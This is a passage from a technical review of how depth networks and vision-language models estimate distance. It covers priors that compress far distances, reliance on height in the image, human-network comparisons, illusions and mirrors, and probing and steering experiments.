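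For distances, it makes sense to apply the formula to the logarithm of depth, because cue errors tend to grow in proportion to distance. A cue that is off by 10 cm at 1 m is more likely to be off by 3 m at 30 m than by 10 cm. If the prior is centred on 3 m with a spread τ of 0.7 in log depth, about two thirds of the training pixels lie between 1.5 m and 6 m. If the cue noise σ is 0.4, a typical cue is wrong by a factor of 1.5. The weight on the evidence is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.16), or 0.754. For a surface 30 m away, even an exactly correct cue gives an estimated log depth of 0.754 × 3.40 + 0.246 × 1.10 = 2.83, which corresponds to 17 m.

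| True distance | 1 m | 3 m | 10 m | 30 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.3 m | 3 m | 7.4 m | 17 m | 42 m |
| Gain | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Gain is the estimate divided by the true value, so a gain below 1 means underestimation. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to any network.

Halving the cue noise to 0.2 or doubling the spread of the prior to 1.4 would raise the estimate for the 30 m surface to 25 m. A developer can therefore reduce the error by giving the network better evidence, such as extra views of the scene, or by training it on a wider range of distances.

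A scale and a shift cannot remove this compression, because the estimates in the table follow the curve 3 · (d / 3)^0.75, where d is the true distance. If an evaluator picks the scale and shift that make the estimates at 3 m and 10 m exact, the 30 m surface still comes out at 25 m and the 1 m surface at 0.3 m.

### Frequent features are learned first

The posterior describes a network that has learned everything it can from its training images. Before that point, how often a feature appears also affects how quickly the network learns it. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter, or weight, would alter the average error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A feature that appears in few images contributes little to that average, so the weights that depend on it change slowly.

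In a simple model of training, two features each have a single weight that should rise from 0 to 1. One feature appears in half of the training images and the other in 1% of them. If each weight grows at a rate proportional to its feature's frequency p and to its remaining distance from 1, it reaches 1 − e^(−pt) after training time t. When the common feature's weight reaches 0.95, the rare feature's weight is only 0.06.

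In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analyzed a network that only had to reproduce patches of natural photographs. The network multiplied each patch by a matrix, so it could solve the task perfectly by learning the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. They described the patches as sums of fixed patterns, ordered by how much each pattern varies from patch to patch, with broad areas of light and dark first and fine detail last. The network learned these patterns one after another, each at a rate proportional to its standard deviation in the photographs. At any finite training time, it was more sensitive to the patterns that varied most, even though its design allowed it to copy all of them equally well.

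Benjamin and colleagues found similar effects in image classifiers. Networks trained on ImageNet responded most strongly to small rotations of a striped pattern when the stripes were near horizontal or vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. When the networks were retrained on pictures rotated by 45 degrees, they became more sensitive to diagonal stripes but kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones. Part of the effect therefore comes from the networks' architecture, because some layers combine overlapping regions of a rectangular grid. The influence of the training pictures was clearer for colour, where shifting all their hues by 90 degrees shifted a network's sensitivity to hue correspondingly.

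None of these experiments involved a depth network. If the result carries over, a depth network will extract cues less accurately from rare kinds of scene, which are also where the prior is most misleading. Longer training should reduce this inaccuracy, but the network would still resolve ambiguous images in favour of the common depths.

### Distances beyond 20 metres

Under this mechanism, depth networks should underestimate unusually large distances. SpatialArena, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, made it possible to check this for many networks at once. It compares 52 models using the same images, alignment and scoring method. It combines 23 public datasets, with 418,929 images in total, and covers five tasks, from single-image depth to tracking a camera through recordings of thousands of frames.

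Chen and colleagues also recorded 30 places of their own, 13 indoors and 17 outdoors, including museum halls, a stairwell, alleys and markets. The laser scanner on their handheld rig measured distances from under 1 m to over 100 m. To fill the gaps between the laser points, they rendered depth from a 3D reconstruction of each place. The rendered depths differed from the laser measurements by 3.6% on average in the single-image test.

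These pictures contain near and far surfaces together much more often than most test sets. For each picture, Chen and colleagues divided the 95th percentile of pixel depth by the 5th percentile. The median ratio was 10 in their own pictures and between 2.1 and 4.4 in four of the public datasets they compared. The best AbsRel for a single image was 4.0% on the public datasets and 14.2% on the new recordings. Part of the increase comes from the rolled cameras.

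To see how the errors depended on distance, they sorted the pixels of 1,688 pictures by true depth and analysed the predictions of ten models. They did the same with five models on 15 video clips.

| AbsRel | Below 1 m | Middle distances | Beyond 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, six best models | 25–35% | 11–19% (1–5 m) | 20–26% |
| Video, VGGT-Ω | 25.1% | 8.5% (2–5 m) | 17.0% |

Errors on single images were lowest at depths between 1 and 5 m. Beyond 20 m, all ten models underestimated depth. The average log ratio of predicted to true depth was −0.18 for UniDepthV2, a specialised depth network, −0.62 for DUSt3R and −1.03 for SenseNova-Vision, a VLM. These values correspond to predictions of 0.84, 0.54 and 0.36 times the true depth, so the three models would typically estimate a depth of 30 m as about 25 m, 16 m and 11 m, respectively.

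In the video test, having several views of a scene helped only partly, even though extra views add evidence that doesn't depend on familiar layouts. All five models still underestimated depth beyond 20 m, with average log errors from −0.14 for VGGT-Ω to −0.45 for the weakest multi-view network. ChronoDepth, a depth model built on a video generator, did worse, at −0.59. It also placed surfaces closer than 1 m about 60% too far away, so it squeezed depths towards the middle of the range.

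Extra views add less information about depth at long range. If a camera with a focal length of 1000 pixels moves half a metre sideways, a point 5 m away shifts by 100 pixels in the image and a point 50 m away shifts by 10. An error of one pixel in matching the two views then changes the estimated depth by about 1% at 5 m and about 10% at 50 m. This shift, called parallax, therefore provides the weakest evidence at long range, where the prior is most wrong.

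### Is the training data to blame?

Chen and colleagues attribute the compression to the limited range of the depth measurements used in training, which rarely cover near and far surfaces in the same picture. This explanation fits the pattern, but they analysed stored predictions without retraining any network, and several other causes could contribute.

One cause is the choice of loss. Many networks learn to predict disparity, the inverse of depth. Mistaking a surface at 100 m for one at 50 m gives a disparity error of 0.01 per metre, while mistaking a surface at 2 m for one at 1 m gives an error of 0.5. Training on disparity therefore penalizes errors at large distances very little. Distant surfaces also provide less evidence of their depth, because their texture and detail cover few pixels. This lets the prior influence the estimate, since a prior has an effect only when the evidence is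 noisy.

Alignment can also produce apparent compression. If a network's errors are random, the scale that best fits its output to the true depths is smaller than the correct one, because shrinking the output towards its average also shrinks the errors. Far surfaces then come out too near even if the network has no such bias. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks that output metres show compression before any alignment (see the comparisons with people below). The results by depth also combine upright and rolled pictures. A typical rolled picture contains a wall or floor within a metre and a façade tens of metres away, so some of the error at both extremes may come from the roll.

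The errors below 1 m help to separate these causes. They could come from a shortage of close-ups in the training images, or from alignment, as in the example above, where correcting the middle distances moved a surface from 1.3 m to 0.3 m. Weak evidence can't easily explain them, because close surfaces show plenty of detail, nor can training on disparity, because it gives close surfaces the most weight. In one video clip, a close-up of an almost flat museum surface, every model had an AbsRel between 11.7% and 37.5%. The view contained no horizon, floor or familiar object that a network could use to infer the distance.

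Chen and colleagues recommend training on pictures that contain near and far surfaces together, with a loss that weights relative errors equally at every depth. Training the same network with and without such pictures, keeping the loss fixed, would show how much of the compression comes from the data.

### People compress distances too

People also underestimate large distances, and researchers had explained this by the statistics of natural scenes before modern depth networks existed. Yang and Purves (2003), in *A statistical explanation of visual space*, measured distances in natural scenes with a laser scanner and used the probabilities of those distances to predict how far away things look to people in various circumstances.

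A lighthouse beam at night is an extreme case, because the sky offers almost no evidence of the beam's distance and the observer must rely almost entirely on a prior. Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026), in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, modelled an observer who uses only a prior to judge the distance of each part of the beam. They built the prior from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes, using the distance to the nearest surface at each angle above the horizon. The model predicts that a level beam will seem to bend towards the ground, as observers have long reported. It also predicts that someone standing at least about 67 m from a 30 m lighthouse, with their back to it, will see the sweeping beams as coming from a second lighthouse ahead. An experiment in virtual reality supported this prediction. The scanner's range ended at 120 m, so the prior contains no distances beyond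 that, and a prior learned from the scanners on cars has a similar limit.

Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, compared people and networks on the same photographs. They marked eight points in each of 654 indoor pictures from NYU Depth V2, a standard test set, and asked people to give the distance of each point in metres. After screening, 742 participants remained, with about 19 answers per point. Kubota and Fukiage then separated the errors into parts. They started by fitting one curve to all the pictures together,

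judged distance ≈ C · d^γ + β

where d is the true distance. An exponent γ below 1 means that large distances are compressed. For people, γ was 0.543, C was 2.37 and β was −0.81. According to this curve, people judge a point at 2 m to be 2.6 m away and a point at 8 m to be 6.5 m away.

They next fitted four numbers to each picture separately: a scale, a shift, and two shears, which tilt the judged scene from left to right or from top to bottom. The residual error is what remained after this fit. The top-to-bottom shear was large. When two points were equally far away, people judged the one at the bottom of the picture to be more than 4 m closer than the one at the top. The four numbers accounted for 98.5% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 46.9% for the single curve. The 98.5% somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because it has four fitted numbers for only eight points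 per picture.

Of the 64 networks in this comparison, 31 output depth in metres. Most of those compressed distances, with an exponent below 1, but less than people did. Their top-to-bottom shear was also much weaker than people's, and some networks trained on driving scenes had a shear in the opposite direction.

To find out whether people and networks make the same mistakes, Kubota and Fukiage used the partial correlation, which removes what each set of answers shares with the truth. If r₁₂ is the correlation between two sets of answers, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the true depth, it is

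(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Two networks that each correlate 0.90 with the truth and 0.85 with each other have a partial correlation of only 0.21 after controlling for the truth. The partial correlation between two halves of the human group was about 0.81, so people's errors were highly consistent. Between people and networks, it was usually between 0.15 and 0.2 and never much above 0.4. The networks that output metres resembled one another more, with an average of 0.42. The classifiers tested on objects in unusual poses also made errors that were more like one another's than like people's.

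Kubota and Fukiage found no clear relation between a network's accuracy and how closely its raw errors, in metres, resembled people's. After they separated the errors into parts, the more accurate networks were more like people, both in how the scale, shift and shears of their errors varied from picture to picture and in their residual errors. Training data mattered more than architecture. Among otherwise identical supervised networks, those trained on indoor pictures made errors more like people's on these indoor scenes than those trained on driving scenes did.

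Kubota and Fukiage (2025) made a larger comparison in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*. They collected new judgments for 16 points per picture in the 654 indoor scenes and in 652 driving scenes from the KITTI dataset, with about 1,500 people for each set. They tested 69 networks and aligned every set of answers before comparing errors. In both sets, the networks whose errors were most like people's had intermediate accuracy, while the most accurate networks made errors like one another's and unlike people's. In a 2026 talk on this work, *Benchmarking Human and DNN Biases in Monocular Depth Estimation*, they reported that similarity to people rose with accuracy until networks were about as accurate as people and then fell, more steeply for the driving scenes.

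These findings are compatible because the earlier study had already found a slight rise and fall in the raw errors, and its steady increase appeared only in the separate parts of those errors. A network has to learn how scenes are usually laid out before it can make the errors people make, but it can then keep improving by using details specific to one dataset that people ignore or can't see. A network's similarity to people also depended on the type of scene, since similarity scores for indoor and driving scenes correlated at only 0.28.

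People put 25% of pairs of points in the wrong order of distance, but only 3.5% of pairs remained unexplained after Kubota and Fukiage accounted for the compression and the four numbers per picture. This remaining rate was higher for all 31 networks that output metres. People thus tend to distort the whole scene smoothly and keep its internal order, while networks make more local mistakes. Their similar compression is evidence that both rely on what is usual, but it doesn't show that they use the same cues.

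### Painted depth and mirrors

The Gaussian formula describes a compromise between a prior and a single noisy cue. Some scenes instead contain strong cues to depth that isn't there. A poster of a corridor has the converging lines, shading and shrinking detail of a real corridor, and a network learns from its training photographs that such patterns nearly always come from real corridors.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 corridor patterns in the training images are real corridors and one is a poster. If a visible frame is ten times as common around posters as around corridors, seeing one still leaves odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of a corridor. If the poster hangs 3 m away and the depicted wall appears to be 20 m away, the output with the lowest expected squared error is 19.8 m. With evidence a thousand times as common around posters, the odds are about even and the best output is 11.5 m, where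 neither scene has a surface. A network trained to minimise squared error can therefore predict a depth that is rarely correct.

Recent benchmarks test such scenes with real pictures. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) contains 468 photographs of pavement drawings, murals and billboards that seem to have depth. Each flat illusion is outlined by hand, excluding any real people or objects standing on it, so any relief a network predicts inside the outline is an error. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images, and found that illusions misled leading networks of every kind tested, including those that use two or more views.

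A second view may not help with mirrors. A camera 2 m from a flat mirror records its own reflection as if it were 4 m away, and when the viewpoint changes, the reflected room shifts in the image just as a real room behind the glass would. Comparing views of a poster does reveal that it is flat, provided the network gives the comparison more weight than the regularities it learned in training. Yao and colleagues therefore used a VLM's general knowledge of scenes to choose, for different parts of the picture, between depth from two views and depth from one. This method outperformed the existing methods on their illusions.

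In *Less Than Meets the Eye*, Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) measured how often twelve depth networks made such errors. They used photographs of printed sheets, posters and monitors from the collection by Yao and colleagues. They aligned each network's output using only the area outside the printed or displayed picture, then compared the typical relative error inside the picture with the error outside it. The error was larger inside on 33.4% of the images. In a separate test on 123 photographs of mirrors, the networks placed the nearest surface behind the glass in 36.9% of cases.

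The figure for printed pictures and screens does not directly measure how often networks are fooled, because a network that made equally large errors everywhere would have the larger error inside the picture or screen about half the time by chance. A flat panel is also an easy surface if the network recognises it, so a network may do well on most panels and still fail badly on some. The mirror figure is easier to interpret, because a predicted surface behind the glass is wrong whatever the error elsewhere. Kubota and Fukiage found that both people and networks made larger errors on mirrors, windows and ceilings in the indoor photographs.

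More training cannot solve the problem completely. A real corridor, its reflection, a screen showing it and a view of it through a window can all produce the same image, so no model can determine from that image alone which surface is nearest. Karim and colleagues used camera movement to distinguish real scenes from flat panels. Their system takes the network's depth estimate for one picture and predicts how the pixels would shift in a second picture if the depicted scene were real, and how they would shift if it were a flat panel. It chooses the explanation that better matches the second picture, and gives no answer if the available movements would not distinguish the two. Across the twelve networks, a single movement reduced the typical error on the panels by 31.5%.

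On computer-generated scenes that no available movement could resolve, a version of the system that always had to answer gave confident answers in 76.4% of cases, while the version that could abstain gave none. In the basic model, movement cannot reveal a clear pane of glass, because a scene behind it shifts exactly as it would if seen directly. The system needs another sign of the glass, such as a faint reflection.

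## Height in the image as a cue to distance

Most single images contain evidence of distance. When objects stand on flat ground below the camera, the bases of the farther ones are higher in the picture, and a simple formula converts that height into a distance in metres. Depth networks and VLMs learn this regularity from their training images. The formula also predicts whether they will overestimate or underestimate distance when the camera tilts or an object is off the ground.

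### Two rules for distance

The ground-contact point of an object is the image point where it touches the ground. If a level camera is at height Y above flat ground, every ground point lies Y below the camera, so the projection formula places a ground-contact point at depth Z a distance y = f · Y / Z below the horizon. Solving for Z gives the ground-plane rule:

Z = f · Y / y

The same formula, applied to an object's true height H and its height in the image h, gives the size rule:

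Z = f · H / h

The camera that recorded the KITTI driving scenes has a focal length of about 720 pixels and sits 1.65 m above the road. In its images, a car that is 1.5 m tall and 20 m away touches the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon and is 54 pixels tall. The distance can be calculated from either measurement, since 720 × 1.65 / 59.4 and 720 × 1.5 / 54 both equal 20.

The size rule requires the object's true size, so a network has to recognise the object first, but the rule needs no horizon and works for objects that don't touch the ground. The ground-plane rule works for unfamiliar objects too, but only if they stand on flat ground and the network has the right camera height and horizon. An error in the camera height scales every estimate by the same factor, while an error in the horizon affects estimates for distant objects most. A one-pixel error in the contact point changes the estimate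 by about Z² / (f · Y), which is 0.3 m at 20 m and 3 m at 60 m.

Combining the two rules eliminates both the distance and the focal length, leaving H = Y · h / y. An object whose top just reaches the horizon is therefore as tall as the camera is high, at any distance. A system that used both rules could compare them to detect that the camera had tipped, because the computed heights of familiar cars would suddenly be too large or too small.

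### Cars pasted into road scenes

By 2019, depth networks were accurate on driving scenes, but nobody had established which cues they used. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four published networks, trained on stereo pairs, on video or partly on measured depth. Of the cues known from research on human vision, they expected only height in the image and apparent size to matter in KITTI's driving scenes. For example, the images' resolution is too low for fine texture or focus blur to help, and the distances are too short for haze.

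They cut cars out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into plausible free places in others, such as an empty lane to the left. To imitate moving a car from its original distance Z to a new distance Z′, they multiplied both its size and how far below the horizon it touches the road by Z/Z′. At twice the distance, for example, both are halved. They increased the distance in steps, up to three times the original. They made one set of pictures in which both size and position changed, a second in which only position changed, and a third in which only size changed.

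When a car's position and size in the image both changed, three of the networks gave roughly correct relative distances and the fourth overestimated them. When only the position changed, the estimates from all four still roughly followed the distance, with slight over- or underestimates. The spread was wider for MonoDepth, the network studied most closely. When only the size changed, none of the four networks' distance estimates changed, even when the car shrank to a third of its size.

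That response makes some sense, because a shrunken car with an unchanged contact point could be a toy car at the original distance, as the ground-plane rule implies. But real cars vary little in height, so a system that used their size would have had good evidence that something was wrong. When the two cues conflicted, all four networks relied on position, despite their different designs and training methods. *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) gives the same two rules for networks that place 3D boxes around cars, and reports that the depth-estimating parts of those networks were not robust to geometric changes in the images.

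### A camera that pitches or rolls

KITTI's camera is mounted on a car, so a network could use a fixed horizon height and be nearly right. Van Dijk and de Croon checked whether the networks did this. On a flat road, disparity decreases linearly with height in the image and reaches zero at the horizon. They fitted a line to a network's predicted road disparities and took the height where the line reached zero as the horizon implied by the network's output.

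In unaltered KITTI images, the true horizon shifts by about 10 pixels either way as the car rocks and the road slopes. The horizon implied by MonoDepth's output moved by 0.60 pixels for each pixel of true movement, where 1 would mean full correction for pitch and 0 would mean none.

The true horizon came from laser measurements, and noise in them would lower the slope even for a perfect network, so van Dijk and de Croon also ran a test without the laser data. They cropped each image at up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, which imitates a camera pitch of 2 to 3 degrees, and compared each result with that for the central crop. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only MonoDepth, they found a slope of 0.71 for this test. In the final version, they report that all four networks underestimated the shift.

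A camera pitch of 1 degree shifts the whole image by 720 · tan(1°) = 12.6 pixels. For the car 20 m away in the earlier example, a downward pitch raises the contact point from 59.4 to 46.8 pixels below the usual horizon. A network that ignores the pitch then estimates the distance as 720 · 1.65 / 46.8 = 25.4 m. If it corrects for 71% of the shift, an error of 3.6 pixels remains, and it estimates 21.3 m.

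| True distance | Pitched up 1°, no correction | Pitched down 1°, no correction | Pitched up 1°, 71% corrected | Pitched down 1°, 71% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.0 m | 11.2 m | 9.7 m | 10.3 m |
| 20 m | 16.5 m | 25.4 m | 18.8 m | 21.3 m |
| 40 m | 28.1 m | 69.3 m | 35.6 m | 45.6 m |

The figures are based on the assumption that the distance estimate for a car shifts as much as the estimate for the road around it. Van Dijk and de Croon did find that camera pitch affected the networks' distance estimates for obstacles. The direction of the error is bad for driving, because a car's nose dips when it brakes, which pitches the camera down and makes the obstacle ahead seem farther away.

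The Gaussian formula for priors predicts a partial correction from a network that combines uncertain evidence about the horizon with the horizon's usual position. People may do something similar. Van Dijk and de Croon cite a prism-glasses experiment by Ooi, Wu and He (2001), in which people judged distance by the angle below eye level, where they expected the horizon to be, rather than the angle below the visible horizon.

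Camera roll adds an error that depends on an object's horizontal position in the image. If the camera rolls by 5 degrees, an object 300 pixels to one side of the centre moves up or down by about 26 pixels. Without correction, a car 20 m away would be estimated at 14 m on one side of the image and 36 m on the other. Van Dijk and de Croon simulated roll by cropping tilted images from the originals, at up to 10 degrees in either direction, and measured the angle of the road surface in the predicted depth. The road surface tilted in all four networks' predictions, but by less than the true roll angle.

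### Obstacles without a shadow

A network that relies on the ground-plane rule can estimate an object's distance without identifying it, which ought to help with unfamiliar obstacles, but it still has to detect the object. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where the objects were.

They then looked for the feature that the cars had and these objects lacked. Colour mattered little, since MonoDepth's AbsRel rose only from 0.124 to 0.130 on black-and-white pictures. Replacing every object with a flat patch of its average colour, which removes texture and internal contrast, raised it to 0.244. A familiar shape wasn't necessary, because the network detected black triangles and placed them in depth according to their lowest point. It also detected a car with its interior removed. When the car's bottom edge was removed, the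 network detected only the two sides, as separate thin objects.

The important feature was a dark strip along the bottom of the object, like the shadow that nearly every car in KITTI casts on the road. With a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick, the distance estimate differed on average by less than 10% from the estimate for a fully textured shape. A white edge contrasted with the road about as strongly but did not make the object detectable. The network detected the fridge and the dog once a black shadow was added under them, but it still cut the fridge off at the gap between its two doors.

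These detailed tests covered only MonoDepth, and all four networks are now old. Van Dijk and de Croon left open whether the reliance on position came from a lack of variety in the training images or from the convolutional design. Convolutional networks treat a shifted object much like the original but have no such built-in tolerance for a resized one. The design explanation seems incomplete given the next results, in which models with quite different designs and far more varied training images also rely on height.

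### The same shortcut in vision-language models

To determine which of two objects is closer, a VLM needs only their order in distance, so for objects on the same flat ground, the ground-plane rule reduces to "higher in the picture means farther away". In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs rely on this simpler rule. They call a pair of objects consistent if the farther one is higher in the image, and counter if the farther one is lower, as when a nearby lamp hangs above a distant chair. They set aside pairs whose vertical positions differ by less than 5% of the image height.

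In EmbSpatial-Bench, a test built from indoor scenes, 80.9% of the depth questions are consistent with the height cue, meaning that the closer object is lower in the image, and 10.7% are counterexamples. In CV-Bench, which uses photographs from several older datasets, the shares for depth questions are 60.5% and 10.8%. Always choosing the lower object as the closer one would therefore give the correct answer for 85% of the CV-Bench pairs that fall into either group. A high overall score on such a test is weak evidence that a model has inferred the layout of the scene.

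| Accuracy | EmbSpatial-Bench, consistent | EmbSpatial-Bench, counter | CV-Bench, consistent | CV-Bench, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 93.1% | 75.4% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 98.1% | 90.8% |

Every model did worse on counter examples. The two strongest models, RoboRefer and Qwen3-VL-235B, did almost as well on them as on other examples in CV-Bench, but still lost around 30 points in EmbSpatial-Bench. RoboRefer is a version of NVILA-Lite trained on more than 20 million additional spatial examples, some with measured depth, and Qwen3-VL-235B is a much larger general model. Counter examples may also be harder for other reasons, since they often involve objects on walls or furniture.

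To remove such differences, Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a set of rendered views straight down a square corridor 2 m wide. Two objects stay at fixed depths while each moves through 16 positions around the inside of the corridor. Each of the 256 combinations is rendered 12 times with varying colours, shapes, sizes and light, for a total of 3,072 pictures. On the ceiling, the farther object is lower in the picture, so height no longer indicates which object is farther. Closeness to the point where the corridor's lines converge still does. People can take the surface into account. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment by Epstein (1966) in which the lower of two objects looked farther away against a background that resembled a ceiling.

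The score on SpatialTunnel is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, "yes" or "no", so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 on consistent pairs and 0.36 on counter pairs, so it leaned towards the wrong answer when height was misleading. RoboRefer scored 0.82 on consistent pairs and 0.77 on counter pairs, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.95 and 0.88.

Min and colleagues could not get these probabilities from commercial models, so they counted correct answers instead. In its default setting, GPT-5.2 was right on 67.3% of consistent pairs and 55.2% of counter pairs. When it reasoned before answering, those figures rose to 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such bias, scoring 90.5% on consistent pairs and 93.3% on counter pairs. The shortcut is therefore common but not inevitable, and at least one model could mostly overcome it by reasoning before answering.

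### Does more training data strengthen the shortcut?

Min and colleagues also trained the three smaller models further on a mixture of five spatial datasets, using from 80,000 to 2 million examples. They conclude that the bias grows with the amount of data, even as overall accuracy improves. Their results only partly support this. The table gives the gap between consistent and counter pairs, in percentage points for the two benchmarks and in hundredths of the score for SpatialTunnel.

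| Gap | Before | 80,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench: Molmo | 28.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench: NVILA | 21.9 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench: Qwen2.5-VL | 22.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| CV-Bench: Molmo | 17.7 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| CV-Bench: NVILA | 34.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| CV-Bench: Qwen2.5-VL | 20.1 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
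| SpatialTunnel: Molmo | 7.8 | 2.1 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 7.3 |
| SpatialTunnel: NVILA | 3.3 | 12.4 | 26.7 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| SpatialTunnel: Qwen2.5-VL | 41.6 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 29.5 |

Between the original models and those trained on 2 million examples, the gap grew in three of the nine rows and shrank in six. It grew most clearly for Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial-Bench and shrank most clearly for NVILA on CV-Bench. In several rows the gap first widened and then narrowed. When the comparison starts at 80,000 examples instead, the gap grew in all three SpatialTunnel rows, though negligibly for NVILA.

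Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. EmbSpatial-Bench has only 129 counter examples, so an accuracy of 40% on them is uncertain by about 8 points either way. A gap can also shrink because a model gets worse on consistent pairs. On CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on consistent pairs fell from 75.5% to 62.0%, while its accuracy on counter pairs barely changed.

The claim holds better for apparent size. In another version of SpatialTunnel, Min and colleagues kept the positions fixed and made the farther object larger and the nearer one smaller. Training on 2 million examples raised Molmo's average score from 0.59 to 0.80, but its drop in score between the easiest and most misleading size combinations grew from 0.06 to 0.25. NVILA's drop grew from 0.04 to 0.21. RoboRefer had a similar average score but a drop of only 0.06. It differs from the other two models in its amount of training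 data, use of measured depth and mix of tasks, so the comparison can't show which of these helped.

### How models represent "above" and "far"

Min and colleagues looked for the same confusion inside the models. They put each question to a model twice with the two objects swapped, so that "above" became "below" or "far" became "close". They then subtracted the model's internal numbers for one version from those for the other. The result is a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction for that relation. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. From the average direction for each relation, Min and colleagues calculated an index of vertical-distance entanglement, their name for the mixing of height with distance:

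¼ · [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

The index would be 0 if a model represented height and distance independently. It would be 0.5 if the directions for "above" and "far" had a cosine of 0.5, with "below" exactly opposite "above" and "close" exactly opposite "far". The measured values ranged from 0.28 to 0.61 for the three smaller models, their further-trained versions and RoboRefer. Left and right were nearly independent of both height and distance.

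A positive index could come partly from the photographs, which were from EmbSpatial-Bench. The farther object is usually higher in those images, so a model that correctly represented both height and distance might also produce similar directions for them. Measuring the index on images where the farther object is equally often the higher and the lower one would settle this.

A second measure, coherence, partly avoids this problem. It is the average cosine between the directions that different pictures give for the same relation, and it was lowest for distance in every model, at 0.04 to 0.18. Min and colleagues found that coherence for distance, measured in SpatialTunnel, correlated with accuracy on counter examples in both photographic benchmarks, at 0.76 and 0.80. Most of the models compared are versions of the same three, so the correlations rest on fewer independent cases than the number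 of models suggests.

### Depth that a model registers but does not use

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) presents evidence that models contain usable information about depth but give answers that don't depend on it. If so, changing how they produce answers might be enough to correct their mistakes, whereas models without that information would need better vision. Zou and Marttinen tested eleven open VLMs on rendered scenes in which depth, apparent size and height in the picture varied independently, so objects could hang above the floor. They also used pairs of objects from indoor photographs with measured depth.

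Misleading height reduced accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models. The accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% when both cues were correct to 7.4% when height was misleading. Height was also the more reliable cue in the photographs. The lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs clearly separated in height, while the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs that clearly differed in apparent size.

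Zou and Marttinen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to tell which of two objects was closer. For each object, they averaged the numbers for the image patches that covered it, and they gave the probe the difference between the two averages. The training scenes balanced height and size, so the probe couldn't rely on either cue alone. On rendered scenes with misleading height, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 99.0% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in only 42.8%. In photographs with misleading height, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when a plain grey image replaced the picture, so it depended on what the picture showed.

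This is compatible with the weak directions for distance that Min and colleagues found. They measured the model's activations at the end of the question, just before it answers, whereas the probe used the image patches that show the objects.

As a remedy, Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal directly. They used the probe's direction to estimate which of the two objects was closer, shifted that object's activations one way and the other object's the opposite way, and then let the model continue to its answer.

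| Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B | Both cues correct | Size misleading | Height misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | 94.4% | 50.2% | 42.8% |
| Rendered scenes, after the change | 99.6% | 90.8% | 71.4% |
| Photographs | 89.2% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Photographs, after the change | 87.9% | 78.9% | 80.6% |

The gains on photographs are much smaller, partly because there was less to correct. The change worsened the two Gemma 4 models' answers on photographs and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on CV-Bench from 95.7% to 93.5%. The change also requires outlines of both objects, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical method. Simply telling the model to avoid the two cues reduced its accuracy on rendered scenes with misleading height from 42.8% to 36.0%.

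### When the picture and the room disagree

Models make a related error when comparing the sizes of objects, which requires allowing for each object's distance. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered rooms with pairs of similar objects and moved the camera towards one of them until the picture suggested the wrong size relation. On 627 such questions, seven of the eight VLMs tested gave the answer that matched the picture 55% to 68% of the time. The eighth, GPT-4o, did so 36% of the time, but it also declined to answer most often. No model gave the physically correct answer more than 33% of the time. Answers followed the picture more often when it conflicted more strongly with the real sizes.

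The same happened with photographs of 35 pairs of real objects. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers from two viewpoints for 30 of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 23, each time choosing the object that looked larger. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so the errors can be identified without measuring the objects.

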